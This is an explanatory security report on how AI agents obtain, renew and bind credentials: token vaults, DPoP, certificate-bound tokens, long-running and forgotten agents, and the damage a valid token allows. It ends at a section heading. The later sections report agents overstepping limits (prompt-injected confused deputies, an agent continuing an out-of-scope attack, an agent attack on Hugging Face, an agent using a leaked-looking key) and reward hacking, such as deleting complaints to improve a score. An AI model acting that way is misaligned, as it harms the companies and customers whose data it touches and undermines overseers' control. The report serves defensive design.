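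A change at the service can also invalidate a stored token without the vault detecting it. AWS warns that its vault can return a token that the user has already revoked at the service. Scalekit's *Manage connected accounts*, which documents a smaller vault, lists other causes of failed connections, such as a password change, an administrator's decision or a refresh token reaching its limit of 30 or 180 days. The agent's next call then fails, perhaps overnight, and the user has to approve access again.

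### Where the risk goes

When a company uses a vault, the refresh token moves from the agent's server to a place that holds many others. Auth0 argues that somebody has to store these tokens, and most developers would do it badly. Its *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes the home-made version as a database of every user's refresh tokens behind a single credential. A specialist can protect the tokens better and keep a record of each token it gives out. An attacker who takes over one agent gets access tokens that expire, and the company using the vault can shut the attacker out without asking every user to reconnect.

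However, a vault is an even more valuable target than one company's credential broker because it holds tokens for many companies' applications. Thieves entered hundreds of companies using tokens from a single application, the chat agent Drift.

Suppose 200 software companies each store their users' tokens, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing them. On average, four companies lose their tokens each year. If all 200 instead use one vault with a 1% chance per year of losing everything, the average falls to two, but all 200 would lose their tokens on the same day, about once a century. These probabilities are invented, and no vault company publishes real ones. Judged only by the average number of losses, the vault is better if it is less likely to fail than a typical customer, and it is probably less likely to fail than most small developers. A bank with a good security team might reasonably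 decide to store its own tokens.

Vault companies can reduce the damage by storing each customer organisation's tokens separately. Auth0's *Token Vault with Organizations Support Is Generally Available* describes separate token records for each organisation, so a consultant who works for two clients connects her Google Drive once for each. Auth0 says this isolation is "guaranteed by architecture", but it offers no outside test. Separate records would help against a mistake in one customer's setup, but probably not against an attacker who controls the vault.

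#### The login to the vault

The calculation leaves out attackers who enter through a customer. An attacker who controls the application's server can ask the vault for tokens just as the agent does. In the calendar example, the attacker needs both the server's login and the user's current Auth0 token, so they can't easily get tokens for users who haven't used the application recently.

Applications that store a refresh token from Auth0 can use it for the exchange instead. Auth0 then requires the developer to turn off refresh-token rotation, which reveals when two parties hold the same token, so a stolen copy could go unnoticed. Auth0 suggests tying the token to the application's own key as a safeguard, but doesn't require it.

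Agents that work while the user is away need a different arrangement, because nobody is there to consent. WorkOS, which sells a competing vault, gives the example of a daily digest that reads a user's Google Drive, files tickets and posts to Slack at 6am. Auth0 handles such cases with the Privileged Worker, in early access since 30 July 2026. The agent signs a request with its own private key, and the request names the user it is acting for. The agent needs only this key, not a token from the user.

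Auth0 limits each worker credential to five connections and 20 scopes, accepts each request only once and lets customers restrict the addresses that can use the credential. Every request must also state a business purpose for the log. Auth0 concludes that a thief with a leaked credential would not get "every user's data", but the limits it lists restrict services and actions, not users. If the digest agent serves 10,000 users, its credential presumably works for all of them, and a thief could collect their files one user at a time. Auth0's *Privileged Worker Token Exchange with Token Vault* states that the application must be highly privileged. Restricting the addresses would stop a thief who has only the key, but not one who sends requests from the agent's own server, like the attacker who gave himself a login to the METR researcher's machine.

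Entra's blueprints have the same problem. An attacker who steals a blueprint's credentials can request tokens for every agent created from it, so a company can limit the damage from a theft by creating its agents from more than one blueprint.

#### Avoiding the stored grant

Some designs don't need to store a refresh token for each service. Okta's *Secure an Imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Agent* describes an agent that exchanges proof of a user's login for a signed statement about her, then exchanges that statement for a scoped access token. Okta's server can issue a new token whenever she is signed in, so there is no long-lived grant for a thief to copy. This works only with services that accept Okta's tokens, which excludes her personal Google Calendar. The 6am digest would also still need another method. According to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS added a comparable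 exchange in April 2026, partly to spare users repeated consent screens.

Subramanian and Sengupta would give each agent a credential wallet, a separate program that holds the signed credentials and never lets the agent read them. Breaking into one wallet would expose one agent's credentials, not those of thousands of users. But users would still need a service to issue and revoke permissions, and Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that attackers could target it.

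### Evidence of adoption

There is very little public evidence about how many companies use token vaults. Vendors advertise how many applications their vaults connect to, and Auth0 quotes satisfied customers, but neither shows how many agents get their tokens this way.

Otsuka and colleagues cite the most relevant survey figures, in which 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys for agents and 21.9% give agents separate identities. They don't give the sample size or sponsor. They say the remaining organisations run agents on credentials inherited from people, which would be about a third if the groups don't overlap. Even the 21.9% is not an estimate of vault use, because an agent with its own identity may still use a permanent key. They also cite an analysis of 27 million program identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. That suggests how many credentials companies have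 to manage, but most of those programs are probably not AI agents.

Other surveys come from companies with something to sell. Zenity, for example, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on agents exceeding their permissions. The survey's findings help sell vaults as well as Zenity's own product, but they don't show whether organisations with vaults had fewer such incidents, which a buyer would need to know.

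## Tokens that work only for the holder they were issued to

The access tokens that agents get from vaults and brokers are usually bearer tokens, which anyone who copies them can use until they expire. A sender-constrained token works only for the program that received it. The authorization server ties the token to a private key that the program keeps, and the service accepts the token only if the caller proves it has the key. The program proves this by signing something with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the matching public key, so the private key never has to leave the program. This requirement is usually called proof of possession.

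Binding a token to a key limits who can use it, and a short lifetime limits how long it works, no matter who has it. Someone who finds a bound token in a log can't use it without the key, but if the token never expires, a thief who gets both can use it for years.

The earlier model of expiry can include both protections. If k is the chance that a thief can also use the private key, the chance that a stolen token works when he tries it is

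k × max(0, 1 − d/L)

If a thief needs five minutes and steals a one-hour token at a random moment, there is a 92% chance that enough time remains. If the token is bound to a key that only one thief in twenty can use (an invented figure), the chance that the theft succeeds falls below 5%. Binding adds almost nothing if the agent's software keeps the token and the key in the same file, because a thief who gets one will probably get the other.

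### Signing every request with DPoP

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an OAuth extension in which a program signs every web request it makes. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), works like this for a mail agent:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and asks the authorization server for a token. It attaches a signed proof that contains the public key.
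2. The server checks the proof and issues an access token that contains a fingerprint of the public key. If the token is an opaque reference, the mail service gets the fingerprint through introspection instead.
3. For each request to the mail service, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The mail service checks the proof and compares the public key in it with the fingerprint.

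Here is a decoded proof for a request to read messages, adapted from an example in the standard, with the long values shortened:

```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tF...", "y": "9VE4..."}
}
{
  "jti": "mail-7c1e90b2",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://mail.example.com/messages",
  "iat": 1791367500,
  "ath": "fUHy..."
}
```

The signature covers both parts.

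| Field | Contents | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The program's public key | It verifies the signature and matches the fingerprint in the token |
| `htm` and `htu` | The request's method and address | They match the request that arrived |
| `iat` | The time of signing | It is recent |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | The service has not seen it before (optional) |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |

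An attacker who captures a whole request gets both the token and a valid proof, and could try sending them again. The address check prevents the attacker from using the proof on another service, and the time check limits reuse to a short period, preferably seconds or minutes. If the service also stores the identifier of each proof it receives, it can reject the second copy. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always practical, for example when several servers handle requests for one address without sharing their records.

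A proof does not cover the body of a request or the query part of its address. If an attacker captured a request to send an email and the service did not check for reused proofs, they could change the recipient and text and resend it while the proof was still recent.

The program also chooses the timestamp, so it can sign proofs for later use. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs a batch of them on a work computer and copies them to another machine, avoiding the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service supplies and can change at any time. Without nonces, a prepared proof still works only with the access token whose hash it contains, so Fett and colleagues advise services that do not use nonces to keep access tokens short-lived.

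### Tying a token to a certificate

The second mechanism uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it has the certificate's private key. Under *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues), the authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the access token. The service refuses the request if this hash doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

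The client signs once per connection instead of once per request. An attacker who copies the token can't replay the signature, because it is valid only for the original connection. The connection's encryption also protects the whole request, including the body, which DPoP doesn't sign. The client can make its own certificate, since the service only needs to check that the caller is the program that received the token.

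When a client replaces its certificate, tokens tied to the old one stop working. If an agent uses a workload identity certificate that changes every hour, it needs a new access token every hour too, even if each token is valid for a day.

### A leaked log, malware and a hijacked agent

How much binding helps depends on what the attacker controls.

| Attack | One-hour bearer token | Bound token, key in a file | Bound token, key in secure hardware |
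|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the token from a log | Works until expiry | Fails | Fails |
| Malware runs on the agent's machine | Works anywhere until expiry | Works anywhere until expiry | Works through that machine |
| Agent follows planted instructions | Works | Works | Works |

Binding stops a thief who copies only the token. It also helps if planted text tricks an agent into revealing its token, or if an agent sends the token to a malicious server that tries it elsewhere. A log of request headers might contain the proofs as well as the token, but each proof works only briefly and for one method and address. The protection fails if the log also contains the private key. The altered GitHub action of March 2025, for example, would have exposed a signing key stored among a job's secrets.

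Malware can copy a key that the agent's software keeps in an ordinary file. If secure hardware holds the key and never releases it, the malware can still ask the hardware to sign requests. The attacker then has to work through the victim's machine and can no longer sign once the company disconnects it. Before that, he can sign proofs to use later, and one for each second of an hour would take only 3,600 signatures. A service that requires nonces would reject these proofs. According to Fett and colleagues, hostile code in a web application could also start a new authorization and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's own key, which would let him work from his own machine.

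Binding a token to its holder does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing it. The same software signs both the agent's ordinary requests and its harmful ones, so the service still receives a valid token and a valid proof from the right program.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that addresses malware and hijacked agents more directly. The paper is a November 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. The design is modeled on the passkey, a key pair that a person's phone or computer creates for one website. The browser determines which site a passkey can sign in to, so a fake site can't trick the person into using it there. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each use requires a person to do something, such as touch a sensor.

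In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware:

1. The authenticator creates a key for one agent and one service.
2. A person reads a description of what the agent may do and signs it with her own passkey. This signed description, the mandate, lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date.
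3. The service checks the mandate and the evidence of how the hardware protects the key, then stores the public key.
4. When the agent wants to act, its software supplies the service's address from the live connection, so the language model can't choose which address the signature covers. The authenticator checks the mandate before signing.
5. If the action needs fresh approval, the person sees a summary on her phone and signs that one action.
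6. The service verifies the signatures and issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key with DPoP.

The billing agent's mandate could allow it to read one repository and submit branches, and require approval for each release. Approval for one release would not work for the next, because the person's signature covers the details of a single action. The service also checks that a counter in the agent's signatures rises every time. If it doesn't, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it.

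#### How far the design has been tested

Ganesan has not built a full version, so he reports no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. His security analysis is informal, and he plans to check the protocol with formal verification tools. From incident reports, he predicts that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two.

In one incident that Ganesan expects the design to block, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keys in hardware would probably have prevented most of that copying, if the services involved had accepted them. Other malware could instead ask the authenticator to sign. The authenticator refuses programs that it did not launch, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't reliably prove which program is asking, and that an attacker with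 administrator rights can defeat the check. Test scripts run by a coding agent are harder to block because the agent itself starts them. The authenticator may be unable to tell their requests from the agent's, and then only the mandate and the approvals limit them.

The mandate limits a hijacked agent in the same way. In another of the five incidents, a malicious issue led an agent to read private GitHub repositories and publish their contents. Ganesan expects a mandate limited to named repositories to contain this attack. But an agent whose mandate lets it read a private repository and write to a public one can still copy text from the first to the second. Requiring a person to approve every public change would help if that person noticed the private text. Ganesan says user studies are needed on the risk that people will stop reading such prompts.

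### Support in agent protocols and login services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still relies on bearer tokens. The 28 July version of MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to send access tokens in the bearer format, and the standards it builds on don't include DPoP or certificate binding. It requires each server to reject tokens issued for a different server, so a malicious server can't use an agent's token at another server. But a thief who copies a token from a log can still use it at the server it was meant for.

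The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have given DPoP higher priority during the year. The *2026 mcp roadmap* listed a DPoP proposal among the topics that core maintainers were not actively pursuing. The later *mcp roadmap* includes finalising DPoP and encouraging its adoption, and the MCP site assigns this work to a group on agent identity that is still forming.

DPoP also protects MCP less precisely than it protects a typical web service. An MCP server usually receives every tool call at one address, with the tool's name in the body of the request. A proof therefore doesn't show which tool the agent called, and the server needs to check for repeated proofs to stop an attacker from reusing one to call a different tool. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a single signed envelope for the token and proof that would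 also work outside ordinary web requests, including over MCP. It is an individual draft by an eBay engineer, not a standard.

The evidence about login services is thinner. Semicolony's *DPoP*, an undated reference page, reports that Auth0 and Okta offer DPoP alongside bearer tokens, and that FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for financial services, does not accept bearer tokens alone. Microsoft's Entra ID can tie a refresh token to a device. Even when a login service supports binding, an agent may still get bearer tokens from a token vault, because the vault can't bind tokens that another service, such as the user's calendar, issues only as bearer tokens.

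### Why adoption is slow

Storing the key safely is one obstacle. Many laptops have a chip that can hold a signing key, but an agent in a fresh container often has no direct access to one. Its software can instead create a key at the start of the task and keep it only in memory. Someone who copies the token from a log then can't use it, but malware that steals both the token and the key can. Copies of an agent must either share both the token and its key or request separate tokens.

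Proxies between the client and the service cause different problems for certificate-bound tokens and DPoP. Large services often end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The server that checks the token then can't see the client's certificate unless the load balancer passes the details on securely, and Campbell and colleagues' standard doesn't specify how to do that. DPoP proofs reach the server because they are part of the request, but a genuine proof can fail if a proxy changes the request's address. Proxies are also one reason to bind tokens, since WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists proxies that decrypt traffic among the places where bearer tokens leak.

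A broker that makes calls for an agent has to sign them itself, so the service's token is tied to the broker's key, not the agent's. If the broker issues tokens to the agent instead, the authorization server can tie each one to a key the agent created, but the agent then has to sign every request.

Services have to do extra work too. With DPoP, they must check a signature on each request and, for the strongest protection, store recent identifiers or supply nonces. A program that lacks the current nonce has to send its request twice, although a service can include the next nonce in each successful reply. With certificates, a service must decide whether to request one before it receives the token, because the token arrives only after the connection opens. The request can make web browsers show an intrusive certificate prompt, so services may need a separate address for programs.

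Many tools that agents use don't issue OAuth tokens. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. DPoP and certificate binding both extend OAuth, so most of these servers would have to change how they issue credentials before they could use either.

Partial adoption of DPoP can also hide a lack of protection. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support DPoP to accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. The agent's requests succeed, but so would a thief's requests using the same token without a proof. Accepting bound tokens this way makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, but a company has to test each service by sending a bound token without a proof and confirming that the service rejects it.

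An authorization server can start by binding only refresh tokens to the program's key, while still issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. This requires no change at the services. A thief who copies both tokens can use the access token until it expires but can't renew it. DPoP binds refresh tokens only for programs without a login of their own, such as an agent on a user's laptop. Programs with a login must already present it to renew their access, so the standard leaves their refresh tokens unbound. If the login is a stored secret, a thief who takes it with the refresh token can keep renewing.

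## Credentials for agents that run for hours or days

An agent has to renew its access whenever its job outlasts its token, which at many services lasts about an hour. Agents are taking on longer jobs, usually measured by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent completes with a given reliability, such as 50%, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need.

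Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results come from METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of them.

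These estimates are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's tests contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed the human times for them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks. It also showed that models do better when a program can check the answer than when the work needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

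Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

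A time horizon also does not measure how long an agent runs, which is what matters for its credentials. An agent might take two hours to write a program that would take a person a week, then wait a day for tests or a person's approval. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, a job that lasts as long as the training does. Okta writes that agents run for days or even weeks, but gives no measurements.

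### How long common credentials last

| Credential | Default lifetime | Maximum lifetime | How a program gets the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, as the role's settings allow | Takes on the role again |
| AWS chained role | 1 hour | 1 hour | Takes on the role again |
| Google Cloud service account token | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the organisation allows it | Requests another |
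| Microsoft Entra access token | 60 to 90 minutes | 28 hours, with continuous access evaluation | Refresh token or the program's own login |
| GitHub installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | App's private key |
| GitHub job token | Until the job ends | 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 on a company's own | Only by starting a new job |
| OAuth access token | Often 1 to 2 hours | The service decides | Refresh token |
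| OAuth refresh token | Often 30 days | 180 days at some services | Server may issue a new one at each use |

The AWS limits come from AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. The Google Cloud limits are long-standing, but a company should confirm them before relying on them.

Role chaining means using one role's credentials to take on another role, and AWS limits the resulting sessions to one hour. Credential brokers are likely to run into this limit because a broker on AWS usually has its own role, which it uses to take on the agent's role with a session policy attached. AWS automatically renews the credentials of programs on its own servers, but a program has to take on its role again to add a session policy. A company can therefore use broad credentials that AWS renews indefinitely, or narrow ones that its own software has to replace every hour.

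AWS rejects requests for chained-role sessions longer than an hour, as a reply on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, points out. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes how this affected GitLab's software for running build jobs. Jobs with a timeout of more than an hour could not upload their files, apparently because the software requested a session as long as the timeout. GitLab fixed this by limiting session requests to an hour.

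Spacelift runs changes to cloud accounts for other companies. Its *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* warns that jobs can fail after 60 minutes if Spacelift takes on the customer's role, because that is chaining. For long jobs, it recommends that the worker, the machine running the job, take on the role directly for up to 12 hours. This avoids those failures but puts a longer-lived credential on the worker, where malicious code in the job would look for it.

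### Effective lifetime

Effective lifetime is how long access continues, counting automatic renewals, before anyone decides on it again. It can be far longer than the lifetime of any single token:

1. A one-hour token stops working an hour after issue.
2. If the agent's software can get a replacement without a new decision, the agent keeps its access.
3. The access therefore ends only when the software stops renewing, a limit on renewals takes effect, or somebody intervenes.

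Suppose a user approves a mail agent once, and the agent receives one-hour access tokens and a 30-day refresh token. The agent can then renew its access for up to 30 days on that one approval. If the server restarts the 30 days at every renewal, an agent that runs weekly never reaches the limit. In HashiCorp's example, by contrast, a database login lasts at most 24 hours, including renewals.

Automatic renewal is still safer than a permanent key, because a stolen access token soon expires. Each renewal also gives the issuer a chance to refuse or to grant a narrower scope. A 20-hour job with one-hour tokens gives the issuer 19 such chances, compared with none for a single 20-hour token.

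However, the issuer gains little from those 19 points unless it checks something that could have changed. If it checks only that the refresh token is genuine, it will normally approve every request. A useful check would confirm that the task is still open, that its deadline has not passed, and that the person who assigned it still has the authority to do so. Okta recommends this approach, in which tokens "renew only when context allows".

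### A 20-hour job under four designs

Suppose the coding agent has to replace an outdated database library throughout the billing software. It spends three hours reading the code and writing a plan, 13 hours editing and testing, three hours rehearsing the change on a copy of the production data, and one hour preparing the release. The company could give it credentials in four ways:

- One long token covers the whole job.
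- Automatic renewal gives the agent a new one-hour token every hour in exchange for a refresh token.
- Conditional renewal works the same way, except that the issuer first looks up the task in the company's task tracker. It refuses if somebody has cancelled the task or if 20 hours have passed.
- With separate stages, a person authorizes each of the four parts in turn. The agent can renew its one-hour tokens only within the current stage, and they cover only what that stage needs.

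Suppose the developer cancels the job in the tracker eight and a half hours in. The agent's software misses the cancellation and keeps running, and nobody revokes its credentials. The table shows how long the agent would keep its access. The last two columns instead assume the job runs as planned and a thief copies a credential at a random moment.

| Design | Approvals | Renewals | Agent's access after cancellation | Average time left on a stolen access token | Average time a thief can renew with a stolen refresh token |
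|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long token | 1 | 0 | 11.5 hours | 10 hours | No refresh token |
| Automatic renewal | 1 | 19 | 11.5 hours, or longer if the job overruns | 30 minutes | Until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| Conditional renewal | 1 | 19 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Separate stages | 4 | 16 | 7.5 hours | 30 minutes | 4.7 hours |

The 4.7 hours is the average time left in a stage at a random moment. That moment is more likely to fall in a long stage, so the average is (3² + 13² + 3² + 1²) / (2 × 20). Splitting the 13 hours of editing into two stages would lower this average but require a fifth approval.

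A single token that lasts the whole run takes the least work, but few services would issue one. AWS limits temporary credentials to 12 hours, and GitHub's installation tokens expire after one hour, so a developer who wanted a longer token would probably end up using a permanent key.

Conditional renewal handles the cancellation best and interrupts nobody, but it depends on the tracker. If the tracker is down when a renewal is due, the issuer has to either stop a healthy job or renew without checking. The agent also must not be able to change the record the issuer checks, because a coding agent that can reopen its own issue could extend its own access. The deadline matters too, because people often forget to close finished tasks.

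Separate stages take longer because the agent may have to wait for approval. If the job starts at 9:00 on Monday and people approve each stage immediately during office hours, the agent finishes editing at 1:00 on Tuesday and waits eight hours for somebody to arrive, so the job ends at 13:00 instead of 5:00. Starting at 13:00 on Monday would cut the wait to four hours. In return for the delay, the agent can't change code during the first three hours, and it can't reach the copy of the production data until a person has looked at the test results. Since agents still fail at many long tasks, somebody should probably look at the work at these points anyway.

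If a company combines conditional renewal with stages, the agent loses access within an hour of a cancellation, and a stolen refresh token stops working when the stage ends. Four approvals are worthwhile for a job that ends with a change to production data, but conditional renewal is enough for a 20-hour job that only reads public documentation.

Surapani and colleagues propose checking the agent's authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. In the example, the agent's first call after the cancellation would fail, even if its token had not expired. This requires an enforcement point in the path of every call, which adds the same delay and risk of outages as a broker that makes the calls itself.

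### Approvals, schedules and absent users

An agent waiting for approval needs access only to the answer. With automatic renewal, the agent in the example would renew its token through the eight hours it spent waiting on Tuesday morning, leaving a working credential on an idle machine all night. It would be safer for the agent's software to save its work, let the token expire and request a new one once somebody approves the next stage.

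Auth0 supports this with Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. A program asks the login server for approval, the server contacts the user on her device, and the program gets a token only if she agrees. Okta says this checks that the agent still has the user's permission just before it acts, not only when it first received a token. The delay can also make an approval out of date. If another developer changes the billing code overnight, the agent should rerun its tests before acting on an approval of the earlier results.

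Scheduled agents need access only briefly. An agent that takes ten minutes to write a weekly report could get a new one-hour token for each run, so a valid token would exist for about 0.6% of the week. With workload identity, the agent needs no stored refresh token between runs, but its permission to request new tokens lasts as long as the schedule does. The company could limit how long that permission lasts by requiring the agent's owner to confirm the schedule every few months.

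Expiry can also cause problems for agents that run infrequently. If a refresh token lasts 30 days, it will have expired every time a quarterly agent runs, and the user will have to approve access again. A developer who gets tired of this may switch to a permanent API key.

Some agents keep running after the user who started them has signed off. According to Okta, the OpenID Foundation calls this "asynchronous execution with durable delegated authority", which Okta takes to mean agents working independently under identities that the company governs and can revoke. If an agent depends on the user's session, a long job can fail partway through when the session ends. Durable authority avoids this by giving the agent its own identity and a permission that outlasts the session. Signing out then no longer ends the agent's access, so there must be another way to end it.

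Okta describes a hypothetical audit in which an agent's task ended on day 10, the employee it worked for left the company on day 30, and the agent read customer data on day 45 with a token valid for 90 days. If the issuer had renewed a short-lived token only while the employee still worked there, access would have ended around day 30. If it had also checked that the task was still active, access would have ended around day 10. Ending access immediately on departure can stop work that the company still wants, so someone has to take over an employee's agents before the employee leaves.

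OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, estimates that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, according to Okta, which sells products for managing agents.

### Agents that nobody switched off

The vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and published its figures in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Nineteen percent had API keys or tokens in their settings that never expire. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

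The figures describe one vendor's customers, who may try out more or fewer agents than other companies and remove them more or less carefully. A few customers with many abandoned experiments could account for much of the 76%. Some of the agents also run monthly or quarterly, so an agent that has been idle for 60 days may just be between runs. The 44% is better evidence of abandonment, since a quarterly agent would have run within 180 days. The 19% covers all the agents examined and could in principle consist entirely of agents in active use, so it is impossible to tell from the two percentages how many abandoned agents have permanent keys.

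Replacing the permanent keys with short-lived tokens would solve only part of this problem. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start when somebody outside the company sent a request to a certain web address, and the agents had no way to verify the sender. If such an agent gets its credentials just in time, the broker issues it a new token when an outsider starts it, even if the agent has been idle for a year. The agent's permission to request tokens therefore needs its own expiry date. In Arrakis's sample, withdrawing that permission after 60 days without a run would have cut off 76% of the agents, including some that run quarterly and that companies still need. A 180-day limit would have spared those quarterly agents and still cut off 44% of the sample.

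## Misuse by the agent that holds a valid credential

An expiry time determines when an agent's access ends, but not what the agent does before then. An agent that received a valid token a minute ago can still delete the wrong database.

### The thief and the holder

The usual argument for short credential lifetimes is that they limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who intercepts a travel-booking agent's token on public Wi-Fi and uses it days later to alter a flight. A short-lived token would have expired by then. But a short lifetime does not stop the booking agent itself, to which the token was issued, from altering the wrong flight five minutes after the user logs in.

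| Measure | Effect on a thief with a copy | Effect on the agent that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends his access, unless he can get a new token | None before expiry, and none afterwards if the agent can renew |
| Binding to a key | Stops him if he lacks the key | None, because the agent has the key |
| Scope | Limits what he can do | Limits the agent equally |
| Issue per action | Leaves him almost nothing to steal | Stops a harmful action only if the issuer refuses it |
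| Revocation | Works once somebody notices the theft | Works once somebody notices the misuse |

Scope works equally well in both columns because the service applies it to every request, whoever sends it. Binding, for example with DPoP, differs most between them.

An agent may rightly hold a token for one service and also use a key it found in a file. With that key, it is in the same position as a thief, even if the key belongs to the company that runs the agent.

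### Three ways a holder goes wrong

Suppose a company gives a support agent a token that can read and delete customer records, and the agent deletes a record it should have kept.

The agent may have been following instructions planted in a customer's message. That would make it a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents and treats every tool the model can see as authority that the agent has all the time. Kim and colleagues also list attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, such as a wrong value in a payment. An agent that pays an invoice with an altered account number does what its user asked but sends the money to the attacker.

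The agent may instead have made a mistake without any attacker, for example by confusing two customers with the same name.

An agent may also misuse a valid credential to pursue a goal that its principals, the people or company it acts for, did not set. For example, it could delete a complaint to improve its score for resolved cases. OpenAI found its models doing something similar in tests, looking up solutions online instead of solving the problems, and calls this reward hacking. Help Net Security quotes the recorded reasoning of one agent that recognised an attack on outside systems as beyond its scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

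In all three cases the service receives a valid token and a request to delete the same record. Nothing in the request shows why the agent sent it, so a check on the credential can't tell the cases apart. The causes need different remedies, though. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that defending against prompt injection will require narrow permissions combined with defences that separate instructions from data. Separating instructions from data would not help an agent that confuses two customers.

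The cause may also affect what the agent does when a service refuses its request. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident probed their surroundings more often in training when the expected tools or internet access were missing. This suggests that a token too narrow for legitimate work could lead some agents to look for another credential.

### How much damage one token allows

Suppose the support agent makes two calls a second and its token lasts 15 minutes. It can make 2 × 900 = 1,800 calls before the token expires. If it goes wrong at a random moment in the token's life, it has time for 900 on average. The number of records it can delete is

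min(records in scope, calls per second × seconds × records per call)

The company has 50,000 customer records, and today's task concerns 20 of them. The table assumes that the agent starts misusing the token as soon as it receives it.

| What the token allows | Lifetime | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting any record, one per call | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Deleting any record, one per call | 5 minutes, no renewal | 600 |
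| Deleting any record, at most ten calls a minute | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Deleting only the task's 20 records | 15 minutes | 20 |
| Deleting any number of records in one call | 15 minutes | 50,000 |

The five-minute token helps only if the agent can't renew it. With automatic renewal, the agent would delete all 50,000 records in about seven hours. With the narrow token, the agent would finish its 20 deletions in ten seconds, so shortening the token's lifetime to any practical value would not reduce the damage further.

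The tokens in the rows for 1,800 and 20 records allow the same action and differ only in which records they cover. Surapani and colleagues list several levels at which a company can restrict an agent, including hiding a tool and restricting the object, recipient or amount in each call. The support agent needs its deletion tool, so only restricting each call would protect the other 49,980 records.

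Two calls a second, or 1,800 in 15 minutes, is faster than some real attacks. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That averages about 41 actions every 15 minutes, though the agents probably worked in bursts. A slow agent isn't necessarily safer, because one bulk deletion can do more harm than 1,800 small ones.

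Damage also depends on whether somebody can reverse it. The company could have the service mark records for deletion and erase them a week later, which would make even the 50,000 recoverable, as long as the agent's token can't erase the marked records early. Delayed deletion doesn't limit the harm from reading, since nobody can recall a customer list once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

Because agents act this quickly, revocation must be fast to limit misuse. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation with a gateway that offered agents a canary credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. The gateway cut off three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after offering them the credential, then refused all 58 of their later requests. At two calls a second, an agent could make 118 calls in 59 seconds. The trap also caught a legitimate agent, which already had the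 correct key but chose the one that looked leaked. It would not detect a hijacked agent that used only its own token.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

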